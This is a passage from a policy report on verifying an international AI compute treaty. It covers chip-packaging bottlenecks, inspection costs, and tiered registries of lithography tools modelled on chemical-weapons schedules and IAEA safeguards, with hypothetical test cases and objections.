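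More interposers won't be enough by themselves, because bonding, assembly and testing need their own capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* points out. Testing is getting slower as packages grow. According to the Tom's Hardware report on CoWoS prices, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and the next generation, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. Chen reports waits of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, but doesn't say which machines take longest.

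Packaging is one of several constraints, along with advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports shortages of both CoWoS packaging and TSMC's most advanced wafers. HBM is scarce partly because it takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The American Enterprise Institute counts logic, memory and packaging as China's three bottlenecks and considers logic the hardest to replicate.

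There is less evidence about substrates. Ushio claims 90% of the world market for machines that expose the most advanced substrates, so this is the most concentrated part of packaging lithography. But a secret programme could buy substrates, or use coarser ones with more layers.

A commercial shortage is also a poor guide to what a secret programme could do. About 15 of the largest silicon interposers fit on a wafer, so 10,000 accelerators need roughly 670 wafers. TSMC's 2026 capacity could process that many in under five hours, and one older stepper could print them in about five days. Bonding would take longer, but not prohibitively long. If a bonding machine placed 500 dies an hour, it would need five days to put 10,000 processors and 50,000 HBM stacks on their interposers. Stacking the memory dies as well, at eight per stack, would take another month.

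### Three hard cases

A plant that makes image sensors could also make interposers with an old i-line stepper. Tom's Hardware says that plants have widely used ASML's old PAS 5500 steppers for CoWoS. Their fields are smaller than a large interposer, so the plant would have to stitch several exposures together, with the wires lined up accurately across the seams. It would also need masks and equipment for making deep vias. A registry that covered i-line might record the stepper's move to a packaging plant, but the entry wouldn't change if the owner made interposers in the sensor plant.

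An accelerator can also do without an interposer. Intel's EMIB-T sets small silicon bridges in the substrate, as TecnoAndroid explains. The bridges still need fine lines, but they use very little silicon. If each accelerator had five bridges of 50 mm², about 40 wafers would be enough for 10,000 accelerators.

A designer could go further and drop HBM. Basically every chip with HBM uses an interposer or a bridge, according to the technology news site The Register, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*. Chips with ordinary memory, such as Google's first TPU, don't need either one. Their memory is much slower, but a conventional packaging line can assemble them.

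In the third case, a packaging house has no chip-plant machines. It buys its interposers, as TSMC will from GlobalFoundries, and only bonds, assembles and tests. It may own no lithography machines, in which case even a registry covering every class of them would not include it. A packaging house that prints its own wiring might own i-line steppers or maskless machines, but it wouldn't have EUV or immersion machines.

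### Registering tools or watching sites

The MIRI draft suggests monitoring packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To do this, drafters could register packaging lithography machines, inspect the plants that package AI chips, or track HBM from its makers to those plants.

The table applies the earlier inspection model. The numbers of machines and sites are guesses, since nobody publishes a count.

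| Approach | Assumed scope | Inspector-days a year | Yearly cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register packaging lithography | 1,500 machines at 200 sites, two visits | 1,975 | €24m | Interposers made on other i-line machines, plants that buy interposers |
| Inspect AI packaging sites | 40 sites, two visits | 320 | €4m | Undeclared packaging lines |
| Track HBM | 12 stacking plants, monthly visits | 576 | €7m | Old stockpiles, chips with ordinary memory |

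Inspectors could visit all 40 packaging sites every month for the price of the tool registry. They would also learn more on each visit, because AI chips become easy to recognise and count at a packaging plant. The plant receives processor dies and HBM stacks and ships accelerators, so the parts it receives should match those it ships or rejects. TSMC claims yields above 98% for its 5.5-field packages. At a 98% yield, a plant that packaged 100,000 accelerators would have about 2,000 rejects. If it also reported 10,000 good accelerators as rejects, its reject count would be six times as high. A newer plant with poor yields could hide accelerators this way more easily, so inspectors would want to count the rejects and watch the plant destroy them. Test machines could provide a second count, since the plant has to test each accelerator before shipping it.

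The number of sites is small but growing. TSMC has five advanced packaging and test plants in Taiwan, and the packaging companies ASE, SPIL and Powertech are taking some of the orders it can't fill, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*. TSMC has also hired the packaging company Amkor to do CoWoS-compatible work in the United States and is building its own plants in Arizona. The Vanguard USA gives their expected opening dates as 2028 and 2029.

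Tracking HBM is attractive because only a few companies make it and it is harder to copy than an interposer. But inspectors would need to account for it to within a few per cent. Patel and colleagues estimate that matching 10,000 H100s with Huawei's 910C chips would take only about 5% of the HBM stacks CXMT is expected to produce in 2026, and under 1% of those China had already acquired. Inspectors would also need to count existing stockpiles early. Otherwise, a state could supply a secret packaging line for years without diverting any new memory.

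Neither site inspections nor HBM accounts would reliably reveal an undeclared packaging line. A registry of packaging lithography wouldn't do much better, because the line could use an ordinary i-line stepper or buy its interposers. Inspectors would have a better chance of stopping the line by detecting missing processor dies and HBM stacks before they reached it. At declared packaging sites, inspectors could list the lithography machines during their visits with little extra work.

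## Ways to tier the coverage

Inspectors can't watch every lithography machine equally closely, so a treaty could sort machines into tiers and set stricter requirements for those that pose more risk. For example, it might require two inspections a year for an immersion scanner but only a declaration for an old stepper. The chemical and nuclear weapons treaties have used similar tiers for decades, and some of the boundaries between tiers have worked better than others.

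### The chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals with both military and peaceful uses, so it sorts them into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it makes in bulk. States must also declare plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals. The US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* say these declarations help identify plants capable of making weapons agents.

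The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets two thresholds for plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals. A state must declare any plant above the lower threshold, and the OPCW can routinely inspect any plant above the higher one. The other groups of chemicals have their own limits, and all the limits are based on annual activity.

| Group | Declare above | Inspect above | Routine inspections |
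|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research and medicine | Every declared facility | Depends on risk |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Depends on risk, at most two a year |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Random selection, at most two a year |
| Ordinary organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some riskier types | 200 tonnes | Random selection, at most two a year |

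The gap between the two thresholds makes the Schedule 2 inspection threshold hard to exploit. A plant that makes 9 kg of the most tightly controlled chemical avoids routine inspection, but the OPCW still knows the plant exists and how close it is to the limit. Cutting production for a year doesn't help, because the rules count any of the previous three years as well as the year ahead. On their first visit, inspectors also assess how easily the plant could switch to making toxic chemicals, which the OPCW considers when deciding how often to return.

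The threshold for ordinary organic chemicals is weaker, because a plant's tonnage is a poor guide to how dangerous it could become. A plant that makes 150 tonnes a year of the less risky types needn't be listed, even if it could switch to making several tonnes of a weapons agent. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts a plant from its definition of a weapons production facility for its size only if the plant could make less than 1 tonne.

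### How the IAEA grades nuclear material

The IAEA grades nuclear material by type and quantity. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates how long a state with all the necessary plants would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The shorter that time, the sooner inspectors have to detect that material is missing.

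| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The boundaries between nuclear materials are reliable because they are physical. An owner can't turn low-enriched uranium into highly enriched uranium by changing a software setting, though a scanner's owner might be able to change its overlay that way.

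Critics dispute the quantities. A critique published by NPEC, a non-proliferation research centre, repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg. The NPPP (2014), a research project at the University of Texas, doubts that the agency could detect the loss of even one bomb's worth in time.

The IAEA's inspection results look better. Heinonen (2017) reports that the agency fully met its quantity goal in 93% of cases at 58 facilities with fresh material ready for weapons use. But meeting that goal shows only that inspectors checked enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity, not that the quantity is right.

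An exemption for states with very little nuclear material turned out to be a worse loophole. Under the original version, published in 1974, these states didn't have to give the IAEA a full list of their material or admit inspectors. The agency's board recognised this weakness in 2005 and revised the exemption. States under the new version still have lighter duties, but they must report all their material at the start and allow inspections.

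A registry could calculate a similar "significant quantity" of scanners, the number that could make 10,000 H100-equivalents in a year. On the earlier estimates, that is less than 0.01 machines for EUV at 5 nm, about 0.07 for immersion at 7 nm, 0.5 for dry ArF at 28 nm and 1.3 for older scanners at 65 nm. The last two figures assume chip designs that nobody has built, and a real fab would need several kinds of machine. Even so, the largest figure is about 200 times the smallest, which supports stricter duties for the finer classes. But every figure is below two, so a treaty could not safely ignore even a few machines of any class.

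### Four schemes for lithography tools

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tiered register of chipmaking equipment. Tier 1 includes EUV scanners, chip-design software, measuring instruments, and key optics and lasers. Tier 2 includes EUV masks and special gases, and Tier 3 covers advanced packaging equipment. The paper names no DUV scanners, but it presents the list as a set of examples that regulators would update regularly.

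The Tier 1 examples include lasers from Cymer, which makes light sources for DUV machines, so the register might track the laser in an immersion scanner but not the scanner itself. The tiers sort equipment by type, but the same declarations, transfer records and audits apply to all three.

The four schemes in the next table vary the duties by tier. Owners of "inspected" machines would register serial numbers, get approval before selling or moving a machine, share exposure counts and accept two inspection visits a year. Owners of "listed" machines would register serial numbers and report sales and moves, but inspectors would visit only if something looked wrong. Unlisted machines would carry no duties.

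| Scheme | Inspected | Listed | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By class | EUV and immersion | Dry ArF | KrF and i-line |
| By performance | Features of 45 nm or less, single-machine overlay of 2.4 nm or less | Features of 45 nm or less, worse overlay | All coarser machines |
| By site | EUV and immersion | Every other lithography tool in the same plant | Tools in all other plants |
| By quantity | EUV and immersion | Older tools, if the owner or site has more than ten | Smaller holdings of older tools |

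Tiering by class is the simplest to apply, because inspectors can check a machine's light source and lens without running it. It covers the tools behind every 7 nm-class chip that a company has publicly shown, and it keeps a record of dry ArF machines in case someone uses them to make more advanced chips. It leaves out KrF and i-line machines, even those in the same plant as an EUV scanner, so inspectors can't use those machines' exposure counts to check how many wafers the plant makes.

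A scheme based on performance concentrates visits on the scanners best suited to multi-patterning. It leaves out dry ArF scanners entirely, and an old immersion scanner could stay in the lighter tier long after its owner fitted a better wafer stage.

Tiering by site gives inspectors the fullest picture of each advanced plant at little extra cost, because they already visit those plants. Under a similar IAEA rule, material exempted from inspection loses the exemption if its owner stores or processes it with inspected material. The main weakness of tiering by site is that it covers no machines in a plant without EUV or immersion scanners.

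Owners could also manipulate the boundaries of a site. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, where an automatic overhead track can carry wafers between them. US rules count them as separate sites, so the one that makes older chips can import equipment more freely. If a registry drew the same boundary, SMIC could keep its immersion scanners in one building and leave the machines in the other unlisted. The treaty could count both buildings as one plant whenever a track connects them, but the owner could then move wafers between them in sealed boxes by truck.

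The quantity scheme spares small owners, such as universities, from paperwork. But the earlier estimates put the average site at about 14 dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines, so a limit of ten would still cover many ordinary plants. It would also miss small plants that could make a dangerous number of chips.

### Six test cases

The cases below are hypothetical, and each owner has only the machines described:

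1. A foundry, which makes chips for other companies, has EUV and immersion scanners and more than a hundred older tools.
2. A 28 nm plant has 15 immersion scanners and 30 older tools.
3. A plant with eight scanners, the best of them dry ArF, buys advanced etching equipment.
4. A power-chip plant has 25 KrF and i-line machines.
5. A university has one i-line stepper.
6. A warehouse holds three early immersion scanners with poor overlay and 20 KrF and i-line machines, all switched off.

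| Case | By class | By performance | By site | By quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV foundry | EUV and immersion inspected, dry ArF listed | EUV and newer immersion inspected, older immersion listed | EUV and immersion inspected, all others listed | EUV and immersion inspected, all others listed |
| 28 nm plant | Immersion inspected, dry ArF listed | Newer immersion inspected, older immersion listed | Immersion inspected, all others listed | Immersion inspected, all others listed |
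| Dry ArF plant | Dry ArF listed | Unlisted | Unlisted | Unlisted |
| Power-chip plant | Unlisted | Unlisted | Unlisted | All listed |
| University | Unlisted | Unlisted | Unlisted | Unlisted |
| Warehouse | Immersion inspected | Immersion listed | Immersion inspected, others listed if a warehouse counts as a plant | Immersion inspected, all others listed |

All four schemes cover the most important machines in the first two plants. Only the class scheme lists any of the machines in the dry ArF plant, and even that scheme leaves out the plant's purchase of etching equipment. The purchase may mean the plant is preparing for multi-patterning, which takes many extra etching steps. If the plant's eight scanners made the 28 nm training chip described earlier, with each critical layer split over two exposures, they could produce about 175,000 H100-equivalents a year.

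A treaty could move a chip plant up a tier when it buys equipment that suits finer patterns. The OPCW already considers how easily a chemical plant could change its production. The three tiers in the register proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues don't mention etching equipment, but Scher and colleagues include etching and deposition machines in their definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment, so toolmakers could report those sales under the same treaty.

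The quantity scheme lists the harmless power-chip plant but misses the more worrying dry ArF plant. A lower limit would include both, along with many other harmless plants. A limit of two machines would cover nearly everyone except laboratories and very small firms.

None of the schemes would list the university's stepper, which by itself is of little use for making AI chips. The site scheme would list it if it shared a cleanroom with an immersion scanner, as could happen at a large research centre.

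The warehouse is harder to classify because its scanners are switched off and have no current overlay figures or exposure counts, but a secret fab could put them back to work. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses the same problem for AI chips. It counts broken or retired chips as working until officials certify their destruction, and it bans salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. The registry could similarly keep a scanner's entry open until inspectors had seen its lens and wafer stage destroyed. Otherwise, an owner could declare a machine scrapped and sell its best parts to a plant that rebuilds scanners.

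### Staying just below a line

One objection is that every tier encourages owners to stay just outside it. The warehouse owner could divide the 20 older machines among three buildings so that none held more than ten. If the limit applied to owners as well as sites, the machines could go to three companies. In a site-based scheme, a chipmaker could put its older tools in a building next to its immersion plant.

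A treaty could ban such arrangements. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would forbid states to split up a group of AI chips to stay below the monitoring limit, or to rotate unmonitored chips among sites to avoid detection. But inspectors can enforce such a rule only if they have some record of what is below the limit. If the three warehouses are unlisted, nobody will notice that one owner controls them all.

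The two-step thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals offer a better defence. A registry could require owners to declare every older machine, while inspectors would visit only sites with more than ten. The registry would then still list an owner with ten machines, and inspectors could see if several such holdings appeared in the same town. A three-year look-back would stop owners from moving machines out just before the yearly count. Inspectors could also visit a few of the smaller sites at random, much as the OPCW does with Schedule 3 plants.

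Tiers based on tool class are harder to evade, because inspectors would notice the lens if an owner registered an immersion scanner as a dry one. The owner could still hide the machine, but no choice of tiers would prevent that.

### Losing track of unlisted tools

Another objection is that technology may change after the parties agree on the tiers. If an engineer found a practical way to make 7 nm chips on dry ArF scanners, a registry that had excluded those scanners for ten years would have no record of where they were. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules have had this problem. States added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England. The convention already banned their use as weapons, because it bans any toxic chemical made for that purpose, but its routine declarations didn't cover them.

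How urgent this is for lithography depends on how much computing power dangerous AI needs. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to for some years. As the computing power needed for a violation falls, simpler and smaller fabs would become useful to a violator. The paper predicts that inspectors will lose the ability to find hidden data centres before hidden fabs, because a fab is larger and easier to detect. If that is right, older scanners would matter more later, when their sales records would be even less complete. But the argument about secret fabs concerns frontier chips, and a state might use a much larger number of older chips instead.

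Supporters of tiers can reply that a treaty could require each state to declare all its older tools once, without inspections. Each state would report the maker, model, serial number, owner and building of every dry ArF, KrF and i-line machine. There are roughly 10,000 of these machines, so if an official spent ten minutes checking each entry for gaps and duplicates, the work would take about 1,700 hours, or one person-year.

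Such a light duty has precedents. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, plants that make ordinary organic chemicals file one declaration and then report only changes each year. The IAEA did something similar for neptunium and americium, two metals outside its normal inspection system. In 1999, its board saw practically no risk that states would use americium for weapons and a low risk for neptunium. The agency still wrote to 39 states to request information on their stocks and exports of both metals, updated yearly, so that it could warn the board if the situation changed.

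Requiring declarations would also give later discoveries more legal weight. Without that requirement, a hidden KrF scanner might be suspicious, but owning it would break no rule. If the treaty required every state to declare its older machines, failing to list the scanner would itself be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove that it had made AI chips.

But the list would go out of date quickly if owners never updated it. If 4% of the machines changed hands each year, in line with the earlier assumption of one sale every 25 years, about 18% of the entries would have the wrong owner after five years, and about a third after ten. Yearly updates would largely prevent this but would mean more paperwork for owners.

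A state could also leave machines off the list, so inspectors would need the right to visit any declared or suspected site, even if they rarely used it. The IAEA's board restored this right when it revised the exemption for states with little nuclear material. A treaty that permanently exempted older plants from inspection in return for a declaration would repeat the mistake in the original exemption.

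### Disputes over complicated rules

Tiers also give states more to argue about. A performance scheme needs an agreed way to measure overlay, a site scheme has to define a plant, and a quantity scheme has to say whether a disassembled scanner counts as a machine. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto a change to the equipment rules. In urgent cases, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the limits on training runs, chip clusters and research for up to 30 days. That power doesn't extend to chipmaking equipment, so a dispute could delay moving dry ArF into a higher tier when the move became important.

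Where the line between tiers falls also determines which countries bear the burden. If only EUV scanners were in the inspected tier, inspectors would regularly visit TSMC, Samsung and Intel but almost no Chinese-owned fabs. Raising a single-machine overlay limit from 1.5 to 2.4 nm would bring most of China's immersion scanners into the top tier. Each government would have a reason to prefer the measure that put fewer of its own machines there. Scher and colleagues worry that applying different verification rules to different data centres could weaken their agreement if others saw the rules as unfair, and the same could happen with fabs.

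Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits avoid disputes over how to interpret vaguer wording, and they cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Such limits work only if both sides agree on the measurement, and a count of immersion scanners meets that condition much better than an overlay limit does.

Drafters could also keep the general rules short and settle details plant by plant. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW and the inspected state normally conclude an agreement for each Schedule 2 site within 90 days of the first inspection. The agreement specifies how often inspectors will come and what they will do. A similar agreement could define a fab's boundaries, including any bridges to other buildings. If the parties disagreed about a machine's tier, the treaty could keep the machine in the higher tier until they decided, so that nobody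 would gain from delay.

A treaty could also limit the early complexity by introducing the tiers over time. For AI chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could bring data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that the delay would give states more opportunities to hide chips. A similar timetable for scanners would start with EUV and end with the oldest machines, so owners would have the most time to hide the machines whose sales are least well documented. To reduce that risk, the treaty could require notice of every sale or move from the first day, even for classes that owners didn't yet have to declare.

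Nuclear inspections also began narrowly. The IAEA's 1961 rules covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. The agency added larger reactors in 1964, plants that reprocess used fuel in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal powers to close its gaps quickly. For a scanner registry, that would mean agreeing in advance who can move a tool class up a tier and what evidence they need.
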